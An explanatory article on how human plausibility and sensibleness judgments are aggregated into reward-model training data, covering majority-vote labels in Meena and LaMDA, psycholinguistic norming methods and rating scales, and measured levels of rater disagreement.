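# Treating disagreement about plausibility as signal in reward data

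## How do judgments of plausibility become single labels in reward data?

A plausibility judgment is a person's graded rating of how believable, likely or sensible something is. Linguists and psychologists collect these judgments about sentences and events, and chatbot companies have collected them about chatbot replies. The people who label or score the items, called raters, often disagree. But most datasets for training AI models keep only one label per item, so a reply that divided its raters looks the same as one they all accepted.

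### Plausible, true, probable, typical and preferred

Suppose a colleague arrives late and explains that a swan had settled on the tram tracks. The story is plausible, since swans do wander and drivers do stop for them, whereas a story in which the swan drove the tram would be implausible. The colleague's story may still be false, because they may have overslept. It is also improbable, because swans cause very few late arrivals, and it is not typical, because the usual cause is traffic. Whether the manager would have preferred a plain apology is a separate question.

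Research on language draws several of these distinctions. *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (2018) contrasts plausibility with selectional preference, the linguist's term for how typical a participant is of an event. Plausibility depends on facts that selectional preference does not explicitly encode, such as the relative size of two objects. Frequency in text is also a poor guide to plausibility. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) gives the example that writers are much more likely to record that a human died than that a human breathed. It treats plausibility as a matter of degree, so an unusual event is still plausible, but less so than a typical one. Plausibility does not follow from category membership either. *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction* (2021) points out that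 a baby plausibly fits inside a shoebox while a person does not, although every baby is a person.

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for plausibility. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) lists sensibility, typicality, combinability and canonicality among the terms used for overlapping ideas, and chooses "event typicality" to mean how likely an event is to occur. It also distinguishes improbable events from impossible ones. Many tests of commonsense reasoning don't test this distinction, because even their wrong answers describe things that could happen.

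In the linguistic papers, "preferred" means the most typical participant in an event, but in chatbot training it means the response that a rater chose over another for any reason, such as accuracy, tone, length, or making more sense. The plausibility judgment applied to a chatbot's reply is sensibleness, or whether the reply makes sense in its context. Sensibleness can influence which reply a rater prefers, but the preference does not show how sensible either reply was.

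### From raters' answers to a trained model

Human judgments mostly enter chatbot training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers gather prompts and have a language model write two responses to each. Raters compare the responses on a scale with several points, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers then reduce those answers to a preference pair, which consists of the two responses and a record of which one raters preferred. Some projects instead collect a score for each response.

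An aggregation rule turns several raters' answers into a training target. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), the most common rule for labelled data in general is majority voting, which keeps the answer that most raters gave. It produces a hard label, which is a single category such as 1 for "sensible" or 0 for "not sensible". A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each category. If three of five raters answer "sensible", the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6 "sensible" and 0.4 "not sensible".

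Next comes the reward model, a model that learns from the human judgments to score responses. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scalar rewards. With rA and rB for the rewards of responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising −log sigmoid(r of the chosen response − r of the rejected response) over all pairs. If training uses all five raters' votes and three of them favour A, the best-fitting difference for that pair alone is about 0.41, which gives 60%. If it uses only the majority verdict,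 it treats the pair the same as a unanimous one.

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No human looks at most of these responses, and the raters' judgments reach the trained model only through the reward. *Differential Voting* (2026) therefore describes RLHF as implicit preference aggregation, in which training merges many people's differing judgments into one scalar function and the choice of loss function determines the aggregation principle.

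Some of the information in raters' judgments is lost before reward-model training. Kagrecha and colleagues found that the major open projects convert graded ratings into two or three categories, so "much better" and "slightly better" are often treated the same. Projects also filter the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, each judged by three to five raters. They rated which response was better overall, rather than which was more plausible, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another, dropped the comparison if even those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their mean to a whole number. Comparisons with a rounded mean of zero stayed in the public release but were not used to train the reward model.

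Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second response. The mean of the three closest answers, 2, 2 and 1, rounds to 2, which stands for "better". That score doesn't record that two of the five raters preferred the first response. Wang and colleagues took wide disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. These are different faults, but they removed the item in either case. For the answers that remained, they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and credit the figure partly to this filtering.

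*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, gives a stricter rule, which is to use three raters per pair and discard any pair with less than 70% agreement. Two votes against one is 67%, so only unanimous pairs remain. If 60% of people prefer response A, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, so the rule discards 72% of such pairs.

### Sensibleness in Meena and LaMDA

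Two Google chatbots provide the clearest case of plausibility judgments becoming training data. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, Meena. To compare it with other chatbots, the researchers asked raters to use common sense to judge whether a reply was completely reasonable in context. Raters were to mark anything "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong" as not making sense. If a reply made sense, they also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. The test set held 1,477 short conversations, and five raters judged each reply.

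Raters agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time on average, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42. Alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. These figures imply that raters answering at random, in the same overall proportions, would have agreed roughly 59% of the time, so 76% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement on specificity was lower, at 66% with an alpha of 0.30. Adiwardana and colleagues called the agreement reasonable for subjective questions, given that they reported only aggregated results. That is a fair defence for their purpose, because an average over 1,477 replies can rank chatbots well enough even if many individual labels are unreliable. The defence is weaker when a model is trained on the individual labels.

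The researchers also built a trivial program, GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. GenericBot scored this high partly because raters gave yes-or-no answers, so a reply that was barely sensible got the same credit as an apt one. To correct for this, the researchers averaged sensibleness with specificity, which gave GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%. Raters found 94% of human replies sensible in the test conversations and 97% in free conversation.

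Google trained Meena to predict text from social media conversations and used the sensibleness ratings only to evaluate it, but it trained Meena's successor on such ratings. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that raters held 6,400 conversations with the chatbot, and that for every response five other raters answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it was sensible. A response counted as sensible if at least three of the five said yes. The paper gives the size of this collection as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 labelled turns in another, probably because only the chatbot's half of each conversation received labels. Based on the smaller figure, this rule reduced about 305,000 individual answers about sensibleness to 61,000 binary labels.

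Raters were instructed to choose "does not make sense" when in doubt, and a factual error was enough to fail a reply. The label therefore mixes plausibility with truth, so a coherent, believable reply with a wrong date could receive the same zero as an incoherent one.

Google then fine-tuned LaMDA on examples that paired a response with its rating, so that the model could estimate the probability that a new response would earn a 1. This classifier did much of a reward model's work, though it ranked and filtered text and did not drive reinforcement learning. When LaMDA answered a user, it generated several candidates, dropped those with low safety scores, and ranked the rest by

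3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

LaMDA replied with the top-ranked candidate. The classifiers also filtered 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and Google trained the model further on those. The verdicts of five-person panels therefore shaped both which reply LaMDA chose and the text it learned from. The finished model reached 92.3% sensibleness, much higher than the same model without fine-tuning.

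That score came from the same three-out-of-five rule, so it does not mean that 92.3% of people's judgments were favourable. A chatbot whose every reply made sense to 80% of people would score about 94%.

### What a panel of five discards

The effect is easy to calculate. If a share p of people would say yes to a reply, and five raters are an independent random sample of those people, the chance of at least three yes votes is

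10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Share of people who find the reply sensible | Chance that a panel of five labels it sensible | Chance that two separate panels give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 43% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% |
| 80% | 94% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

The bottom row supports majority voting. When a question has one right answer and each rater errs 10% of the time, the majority of five raters is wrong less than 1% of the time. But further up the table, a reply that 60% of people find sensible gets the label "sensible" about 68% of the time, and a reply that 40% find sensible gets it about 32% of the time. In both cases, a second panel would reverse the label more than 40% of the time, yet the label is recorded in the data the same way as a unanimous one.

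Three yes votes and five yes votes both produce a 1, so the label doesn't record how much the panel disagreed. It doesn't record "maybe" answers either. Two yes votes and three maybes produce a 0, the same label as five noes, although nobody on the first panel rejected the reply.

The degree of plausibility is lost even earlier, because the form has no place for annotators to say how sensible a reply is. Kagrecha and colleagues illustrate this with public policy. An abortion policy and a traffic policy might each win 60% approval on a yes-or-no question, while a finer scale would show opinions clustered at the extremes on abortion and near the middle on traffic. Even a soft label made from the yes-or-no answers would be the same for both policies.

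The label also omits who disagreed. Two "no" answers from raters who share a dialect or an age group might mean the reply makes less sense to that group, while two scattered at random might be mistakes. *LaMDA* acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its raters and that the team "did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers".

Preference pairs have a similar gap, because a choice between responses does not record whether the rejected response was acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) measured acceptability, which is closer to sensibleness than preference is, but not the same. At least two thirds of raters accepted response A on 79 prompts, response B on 80 and response C on 73. Keeping only the best-supported response for each prompt discarded 30% of the acceptances for A, 55% for B and 80% for C. Response C therefore looked marginal in the resulting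 signal, although a large majority had accepted it nearly as often as the other two.

### Human and AI feedback in current pipelines

Developers now use AI judges as well as human panels. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of feedback for answers that no program can check: preferences between responses, and rubrics, which list criteria for scoring a response. People or AI judges can provide either form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the cost of a human comparison at $2 to $5 and describes AI judges as ten times cheaper and in 85–90% agreement with humans.

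NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. The reward model learned from human preferences through NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 framework. If its training data was filtered as Wang and colleagues describe, it was not trained on the comparisons on which raters differed most. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) starts with the reward from such pairwise comparisons and adds bonuses for brevity.

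Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also draws on both sources. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Its announcement *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution, a document describing the values Anthropic wants it to have, to produce training data that includes rankings of possible responses.

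*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines newly collected preference data with a judge that scores each response on several rubrics, and averages those scores, whereas earlier versions used one overall score. The average is finer-grained than a yes or no, but it is still one number per response.

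## How is plausibility measured with human raters?

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, collected plausibility judgments decades before chatbot companies did. They mostly use norming, in which one group rates the items before a different group encounters them in an experiment. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether implausible words slow readers down must first check that ordinary readers find those words implausible, and that the words don't also differ from the plausible ones in length, frequency or predictability.

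### A norming study step by step

For a study of how German readers deal with unexpected words, Haeuser and Kray (2022, *How odd*) wrote 45 sentence openings and gave each one three endings. In one example, Sophie goes to the yard every evening and milks the cows, the sheep or the signs. The first ending is predictable, the second is unpredictable but somewhat plausible, and the third is deeply implausible. Forty-four German speakers who did not take part in the reading experiment rated all 135 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. In the example given in the instructions, a religious widow who goes to church every Sunday gets a 7, one who goes to the graveyard gets a 3, and one who goes to the canvas gets a 1. Raters were also told to use the full scale.

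Each rater saw only one ending of each sentence, because someone who has just read about cows may judge the sheep by comparison with them. Haeuser and Kray spread the sentences over three lists, with 14 to 16 raters for each. The standard way to build such lists is a Latin square, which Bross (2019) recommends in *Acceptability Ratings in Linguistics*, a tutorial for beginners. The first list takes ending 1 of the first sentence, ending 2 of the second and ending 3 of the third, and each later list shifts every choice by one. Every rater then sees all three kinds of ending but never two versions of one sentence. Connell and Keane (2004) went further and divided 96 pairs of sentences into eight groups of 12, so that no noun, verb or adjective came up twice in a group. Each pair got about five ratings, from 40 raters in all.

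Haeuser and Kray's predictable sentences averaged 6.56, the somewhat plausible ones 3.94 and the deeply implausible ones 1.41. But individual sentences in the middle group ranged from 1.06 to 6.64. With lists of this size, a mean of 1.06 is only possible if fifteen raters chose 1, the lowest score, and one chose 2. The researchers had written that ending to be somewhat plausible. Researchers norm their items because writers' intuitions about their own sentences can be this far off.

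Bross argues for using several raters and several items because speakers differ, and any one of them may be tired, or may prefer cats and so dislike a sentence about dogs. Testing several sentences of the same kind reduces the effect of these quirks. This works for a linguist studying that kind of sentence, but reward data must provide a dependable score for each response, so extra items cannot make up for having few raters per item.

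### The instruments

The most common instrument is the Likert scale, a row of ordered options, usually five, seven or nine. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, argue that a slider from 0 to 100 only divides the same underlying judgment into more regions, and that raters are likely to favour multiples of 5 and 10. A yes-or-no question, like those used to rate Meena's replies, can't record degrees of plausibility.

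In magnitude estimation, raters see a reference item with a score of 100 and score every other item relative to it, so an item twice as plausible gets 200. The method assumes that people can judge ratios, which is doubtful for a quality with no clear zero.

In forced choice, raters pick the better of two items instead of giving numbers. Thurstone scaling turns these choices into scores by placing each item on a hidden scale. It assumes that the further apart two items are, the more often raters choose the higher one, and it finds the positions that best fit the choices. The Bradley-Terry model used for reward models works on the same principle, but uses a slightly different curve to relate distance to the probability of choosing the higher item.

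The cloze task measures predictability rather than plausibility. People see a sentence with its ending removed and fill in the gap, and the share who supply a given word is its cloze probability. In a pretest with 40 speakers, Haeuser and Kray's predictable endings had an average cloze probability of 0.77. Almost nobody produced either of the other two kinds of ending, yet the plausibility ratings for those two kinds were 2.5 points apart. When people read the sentences, unpredictable nouns slowed them immediately, while deeply implausible ones caused a further delay only over the next two words.

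### Which instruments give stable answers?

Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, compared several of these instruments on the same 300 English sentences. They measured acceptability, meaning how natural or well formed a sentence sounds. The sentences came from 150 pairs in a linguistics journal, where linguists had marked one of each pair as acceptable and the other as not. One group of raters judged the same sentences twice, with a spot-the-difference puzzle in between, and a second group judged once. The researchers could therefore see how much people disagree with themselves as well as with others.

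They also tested whether a researcher who used the same method twice would reach the same conclusion about which sentence of a pair was better. In the table, "matched pairs" means that raters compared the two sentences of a journal pair, and "random pairs" means that they compared sentences drawn from the whole set. The Thurstone scores come from the random pairs.

| Method | Conclusions that changed when the same raters repeated the task (of 150) | Conclusions that changed with new raters (of 150) | Pairs with no significant difference at first |
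|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Thurstone scaling | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Matched pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for each rater's habits | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, unadjusted | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Random pairs, raw share of wins | 26 | 27 | 49 |

The differences in the first two columns were not statistically significant, but those in the last column were. All the methods were fairly reliable. Among those that place every sentence on one scale, Likert ratings did best. They correlated with the Thurstone scores at 0.95, which is about as close as the agreement when either method was repeated with new raters. Reliability levelled off at about 100 raters, or 13 ratings per sentence.

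Matched pairs were the most sensitive method, but unlike the others, they sometimes produced a significant preference for one sentence with a small sample and later for the other sentence. Even with the full sample, they contradicted the linguists on 14 of the 150 pairs, while no other method did so on more than two. For example, raters preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt". Langsford and colleagues suggest that the side-by-side layout drew attention to the link between "green" and "leaves", since methods that showed the sentences separately favoured "burnt".

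A preference pair in reward data has the same structure, because the rater compares two responses to one prompt. If the finding carries over, these pairs detect small differences well but can exaggerate whatever feature distinguishes the responses. They also provide no common scale for responses to different prompts.

These results should be applied to plausibility with some caution, because they are about acceptability. "Sophie milks the signs" is well formed but implausible. Langsford and colleagues' raters had to pass a quiz before they could start, and "how likely the sentence is to be true" was one of the wrong answers. Linguists also use matched pairs partly to hold plausibility constant. Plausibility depends on what each rater knows about the world, so raters could well agree about it less than these results suggest.

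### A scale with a name for every point

In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) designed a scale specifically for plausibility. Raters read a sentence and then judge how plausible a second statement about the same situation is.

| Rating | Situation | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5, very likely | Sam buys a new clock | The clock runs |
| 4, likely | Dave finds an axe in his garage | There is a car in the garage |
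| 3, plausible | Tom's teammate in the army accidentally shoots him | The teammate dies |
| 2, technically possible | Two friends play a heated game of checkers | Someone shoots the checkers |
| 1, impossible | Friends go swimming in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

The labels come from linguists' work on words for likelihood, which can be ordered from "impossible" through "possible" and "likely" to "very likely". Zhang and colleagues split "possible" into "technically possible" and "plausible", making "plausible" the midpoint of their scale. In Haeuser and Kray's instructions, however, "plausible" described a rating of 7. A researcher would have to convert the two sets of ratings before pooling them.

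The scale also distinguishes agreement that an outcome is uncertain from disagreement about the outcome, which yes-or-no labels can confuse. For example, every rater can be completely confident that a flipped coin could plausibly land heads, even though the chance is only one half. A unanimous 3 means that raters agree the outcome is uncertain. An even split between yes and no could mean the same, or it could mean that half the raters are sure of yes and half are sure of no.

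Raters judged whether the statement would be true during the situation or shortly afterwards. The researchers reasoned that without this limit, most statements are technically plausible in some imaginary world. Raters could tick a separate box for statements that made no sense because they were ungrammatical or incomplete. They ticked it for about a quarter of the statements, most of which a computer had generated, and the researchers removed them. Google's sensibleness ratings for Meena and LaMDA had no such box, so a garbled reply and a clear but unlikely one could both be rated "does not make sense".

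To recruit raters, the team ran a pilot and kept the examples on which all five raters agreed. It then gave some of these to new candidates and admitted people whose answers agreed closely with one another's. This screens out people who misunderstand the scale. It may also screen out people who understand it but see the world differently, so a panel recruited this way will probably disagree less than the public. Three raters judged each example, and the team used the median as the label. On average, each example cost 1.99 cents and took 21 seconds of work.

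Later studies have reused the scale. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) collected five ratings for each answer option, and no rater judged more than one option per question. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by a language model can sway people's ratings. Text that raters read beside an item can therefore affect its rating, which matters if a chatbot's reply includes its own justification.

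### What are raters doing when they judge plausibility?

Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, propose that people judge a scenario's plausibility by how well it fits what they already know. People first picture the scenario and fill in the missing links. If a bottle falls off a shelf and smashes, they infer that the fall broke it. Then they assess the fit. A scenario seems more plausible when several pieces of knowledge support the link. It seems less plausible when the explanation is long or relies on things nobody mentioned, such as the extremely hot floor needed for a falling bottle to melt.

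Connell and Keane based the theory on their earlier experiments, in which people rated pairs of sentences for plausibility from 0 to 10. When a waitress dropped a cup and the cup smashed, the average rating was 9.8. It was 6.8 if the second sentence said that the cup was delicate, 4.2 if the cup glistened and 2.0 if it floated. They turned the theory into a computer program that rates each pair using the number of possible explanations, their average length, and how many of them need no invented details. Its ratings correlated at 0.78 with the human averages over 60 sentence pairs. They wrote the program's background knowledge by hand, but without consulting the test sentences.

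Raters scored the statement that a dropped cup was delicate three points lower than the statement that it smashed, although a dropped cup is not unlikely to be delicate. Ratings of this kind therefore reflect both how probable the second statement is and how well it fits with the first. The same may apply to chatbot replies, where a true statement that doesn't follow from the question could get a low sensibleness score.

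The theory also suggests why raters disagree. If a pack of hounds sees a fox and growls, one person may think of hunting and another of fear or pain. They may still give the same rating, or their ratings may differ because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Connell and Keane built this variety into the program by averaging over the explanations that a group might consider. But they only compared its output with average ratings, so the results don't show whether it can predict which raters will disagree with each other.

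### Why an average of 3 can mean two things

Suppose ten people rate one statement and all choose 3 on a five-point scale. Ten others rate a second statement, and five choose 1 while five choose 5. Both statements have a mean of 3, although nobody rated the second one 3. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are, is 0 for the first and about 2 for the second, but a dataset that keeps only the mean omits this difference.

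Taylor and colleagues discuss ratings of words on a scale from very masculine to very feminine. "Name" and "bridegroom" both average near the midpoint, but people agree that "name" is neutral and disagree about "bridegroom", which contains both "bride" and "groom". In 2018 the psychologist Pollock used similar data on concrete and abstract words to argue that averages in the middle of a scale mostly reflect polarised answers, and that rating scales are unsuitable for qualities like concreteness. Neath and Surprenant replied in 2020 that average concreteness ratings predicted people's memory for words equally well whether or not raters had agreed about them.

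Taylor and colleagues also object that ratings can look polarised when opinions aren't. For example, opinions about a statement may form a single hump around the middle of a hidden scale, while raters treat 2, 3 and 4 as narrow categories and use 1 and 5 for everything else. If the boundaries between the five options lie at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations from the centre of the hump, 38% of people will answer 1 and another 38% will answer 5. To find out whether a statement divided its raters, a researcher has to know how the same people use the five options on other items.

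### Separating the item from the rater's habits

A cumulative link mixed model does this by analysing all the ratings together. It treats each rating as the visible result of a hidden value, which is the sum of the item's position, the rater's general tendency to score high or low, and random variation. Boundaries divide the hidden scale into one region per option, and the rater's answer depends on the region in which the value falls. For a boundary b between options k and k + 1,

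P(rating is k or lower) = Φ((b − item − rater) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the amount of random variation. The model estimates the boundaries from the data, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. In the simpler version s is the same throughout. A fuller version estimates it for each item and each rater, which gives every item a measure of disagreement as well as a position.

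Taylor and colleagues first tested the method on simulated ratings, for which they knew the correct answers. They created 100 items with 25 ratings each and converted the same hidden values to ratings using five patterns of five-point scale use. A hidden value of 2.5 became a 3, a 4 or a 5, depending on the pattern. Simple means were accurate only if the steps between scale points were equal, whereas the models recovered the items' positions under all five patterns. Adjusting for individual raters helped most when raters varied more than items did. Standard deviations were even less trustworthy than means, because the ends of the scale limit them. Items with a true spread of 8 showed a spread of only 1.5 to 2 in the ratings.

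The team then reanalysed 81,199 real ratings, in which 677 people had judged how similar pairs of letters look on a seven-point scale. The region for a rating of 6 was more than two and a half times as wide as the region for a 4. In the raw data, items in the middle of the scale showed the most disagreement, but this pattern disappeared once the model accounted for the unequal steps. When the researchers split the data in half 100 times and compared the results, the model's scores were more consistent than simple means over most of the scale, but less consistent for pairs that nearly everyone rated 1, where the ratings contain little information.

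These were judgments about the shapes of letters. In a later conference abstract, *How to (Better) Norm Word Ratings*, Taylor names sentence plausibility as another quality that is hard to measure and recommends the same models as a general solution. Haeuser and Kray had already used such a model for their plausibility ratings.

The correction's practical importance is less certain. Taylor and colleagues say that mean ratings are good enough for ranking items but cause problems when the distances between items matter. Langsford and colleagues found that averaged Likert ratings, once adjusted for each rater's habits, agreed almost perfectly with Thurstone scores, which don't depend on a rating scale. The distortion therefore seems small for acceptability. A reward model does use distances, however, because the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability under the Bradley-Terry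 formula.

A more basic limit is that the model assumes opinions about each item cluster around a single point. When an item splits people into two camps, the model places it between them and gives it a large spread. The large spread is a sign that something is unusual, but it doesn't show that there are two camps or who belongs to them.

### What could reward data borrow, and at what cost?

Better instructions are the easiest improvement. Developers could give an example for several points on the scale and provide separate boxes for garbled text and factual errors, which would add a few seconds per item. They could also keep every rating with an anonymous rater number, which requires little more than storage and is necessary for fitting a mixed model later. Taylor and colleagues fitted the simple version to their 81,199 ratings in a couple of minutes and the fuller one in several hours.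 Each rater must judge many items for the model to work, and in the letter study they judged more than 100 each.

Attention checks cost some data. In Langsford and colleagues' study, 60 of the 611 people recruited failed at least one.

Separate lists are harder to adopt because a rater must see both responses in a preference pair. Developers would have to collect plausibility ratings in an additional task, where each rater reads the prompt and judges only one of the two responses.

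Larger panels cost the most. At $2 per judgment, the low end of the range in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, labelling the 40,476 comparisons in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data would cost about $240,000 with three raters each and about $1.05 million with thirteen. Using thirteen raters on a sample of 2,000 comparisons would cost $52,000. Thirteen raters are enough for a stable average but not to measure disagreement precisely. If 60% of people find a reply sensible, the share in a random panel of thirteen will typically differ from 60% by about 14 percentage points.

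Developers could also ask some raters to judge the same items twice, as Langsford and colleagues did. This doubles the cost of those judgments, but it shows how often raters disagree with themselves.

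## How much do people disagree about what is plausible?

How many raters an item needs depends on how much people disagree about it, which varies with the kind of content. People agree most about plain facts, especially facts about the physical world. They agree less about how someone will feel or behave, and even less about customs that differ from place to place. For abstract statements, the level of agreement depends on what researchers ask. No single percentage covers all of these, because the studies differ in their questions, panels and definitions of agreement.

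### Physical and abstract events

Eichel and Schulte im Walde collected ratings of concrete and abstract events for *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*. They extracted events made up of a subject, a verb and an object from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. To make implausible events, they replaced two of the three words at random. For example, "law prohibits discrimination" is a plausible abstract event, "humour requires merger" is an implausible one, and "rain breaks belly" is an implausible physical one. They sampled 1,080 of the extracted events and 1,080 of the altered ones, each set spread evenly over 27 combinations of concrete, abstract and in-between words. Ten raters in the United States and Britain judged each event with a slider.

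After cleaning the data, the researchers had 15,571 ratings of 1,733 events. They counted a verdict as the majority view only if at least 70% of an event's raters shared it.

| Verdict | Events from Wikipedia | Scrambled events |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for plausible | 622 (72%) | 309 (35%) |
| Majority for implausible | 11 (1%) | 46 (5%) |
| No 70% majority | 229 (27%) | 516 (59%) |

The average event had about nine ratings. With nine raters, a 70% majority takes seven votes, so a six-to-three vote counts as no majority. Even if 80% of people found an event plausible, a random panel of nine would fall short of seven votes 26% of the time. The 27% of Wikipedia events without a majority is therefore compatible with broad agreement, but the 59% for scrambled events is too high for that.

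Eichel and Schulte im Walde conclude that implausible events cause more disagreement. However, a majority of raters judged only 46 of the 871 scrambled events "implausible". People can often make sense of a random combination of words. For example, the researchers wrote "water cuts ball" as a clearly implausible test item to catch careless raters, but later dropped it because a high-pressure jet might cut a ball. Their result is mostly about events of uncertain plausibility, and people may well agree about clearly impossible ones.

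*STRIVE* (2026) had eight trained raters grade 30 sets of four sentences on a four-point scale, where 4 was the least plausible. The average rating was 1.21 for the most plausible kind of sentence, 1.89 and 2.58 for the two kinds in between, and 3.86 for the least plausible kind. Raters largely agreed about the most and least plausible kinds, since an average of 1.21 requires at least 79% of the ratings to be 1, and an average of 3.86 requires at least 86% to be 4. An average of 2.58 means that some ratings were 1 or 2 and others were 3 or 4, but it doesn't show whether raters disagreed about the same sentences.

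A majority of raters judged Wikipedia events plausible more often when the events were made of abstract words than when they were made of concrete ones. This was true even of some groups of scrambled events, when most of their words were abstract. Eichel and Schulte im Walde suggest that concrete words call up a stable mental image, so people notice when something violates it. Abstract words allow more interpretations, and raters may use their imagination to find one that makes the event plausible.

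Two of the researchers' decisions affected how much disagreement they found. They started the slider in the middle and rejected ratings left there, so raters who considered an event neither plausible nor implausible had to pick a side, and nine undecided raters could look like a divided panel. Their data cleaning, in contrast, reduced disagreement. It cut the ratings from 22,593 to 15,571, partly by removing raters who called more than 75% of their Wikipedia events implausible and raters whose average agreement with others was 40% or less. Many of these people were probably careless, since the job paid two cents per event, but some may only have had unusual views, as with Zhang and colleagues' screening.

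Even among the raters who remained, two people who judged the same event chose the same side only 64% of the time on average. Raters who ignored the events and answered "plausible" at the overall rate of 69% would have agreed 57% of the time.

### Social situations

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta and colleagues found that raters agreed less about the plausibility of answers to social questions than to general ones. They took 125 questions from Social IQa, a test about people's feelings and actions with three options per question, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a general test with five. Raters in the United States gave five ratings for each option, 5,000 in all. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.46 for the social questions and 0.64 for the general ones.

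The researchers suspect that social situations are harder to judge, but part of the gap may come from the options themselves. Alpha compares the disagreement within each item with the disagreement that would result from shuffling the ratings among all items, so it tends to be lower when the items are similar in plausibility. The least plausible option averaged 1.43 out of 5 in the general questions, close to "impossible", but 2.12 in the social ones, so raters had fewer absurd options to agree on in Social IQa.

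In each set, the option with the highest average rating differed from the test's official answer on 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%). One of these questions is how Ash will feel, given that Ash "redeemed themselves after retaking the test they failed".

| Answer | Five ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| Proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

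"Proud" scored highest, but the official answer is one of the other two. Each of the fifteen people in the table rated only one option, so nobody compared the three feelings. The order is also fragile, since "relieved" would have tied with "proud" if the person who gave it a 2 had given it a 5.

Twelve of the fifteen ratings were 4 or 5, so most raters found the answer they saw likely. The clearest split was over "accomplished", which three people rated 4 or 5 and two rated 2. Palta and colleagues use this question to illustrate ambiguity, because choosing an answer requires an unstated assumption. Someone who imagines Ash studying for weeks may expect Ash to feel accomplished, while someone who imagines a narrow pass may expect only relief.

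Chance must account for some of the mismatches, since each option had only five ratings, but it can't easily account for all of them. When raters saw all the options together and picked the best one, the majority chose the official answer for about 93% of the questions where the plausibility ratings had supported it, but for only 71% of the others. Raters also agreed less about the best answer when the top two options had similar plausibility ratings.

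### Everyday beliefs

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested a much wider range of statements. They gathered 4,407 claims from news articles, campaign emails, proverbs, AI datasets and people they asked directly. They had 2,046 people judge 50 claims each, which gave about 23 ratings per claim. Participants said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. The study shows how far people share the background knowledge that plausibility judgments rely on, although it measures agreement rather than plausibility, and people can find a claim believable and still reject it.

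The researchers scored each claim on two qualities. Consensus is

2 × |share who agree − 0.5|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous answer in either direction. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The overall score, called commonsensicality, is the square root of consensus times awareness. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected most others to agree. The claim's consensus is therefore 73%, its awareness 95% and its overall score 83%. By contrast, only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 14%.

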